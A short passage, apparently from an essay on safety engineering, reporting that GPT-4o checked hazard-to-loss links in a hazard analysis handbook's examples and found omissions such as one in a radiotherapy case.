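Checking existing work may suit a language model better. Raeisdanaei and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which hazards in five of the handbook's examples could lead to which losses. It found every link the handbook lists and proposed others, some of which were real omissions. In the radiotherapy example, the handbook does not link unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation with injury to a non-patient. An engineer can confirm or reject a suggestion like that in seconds.
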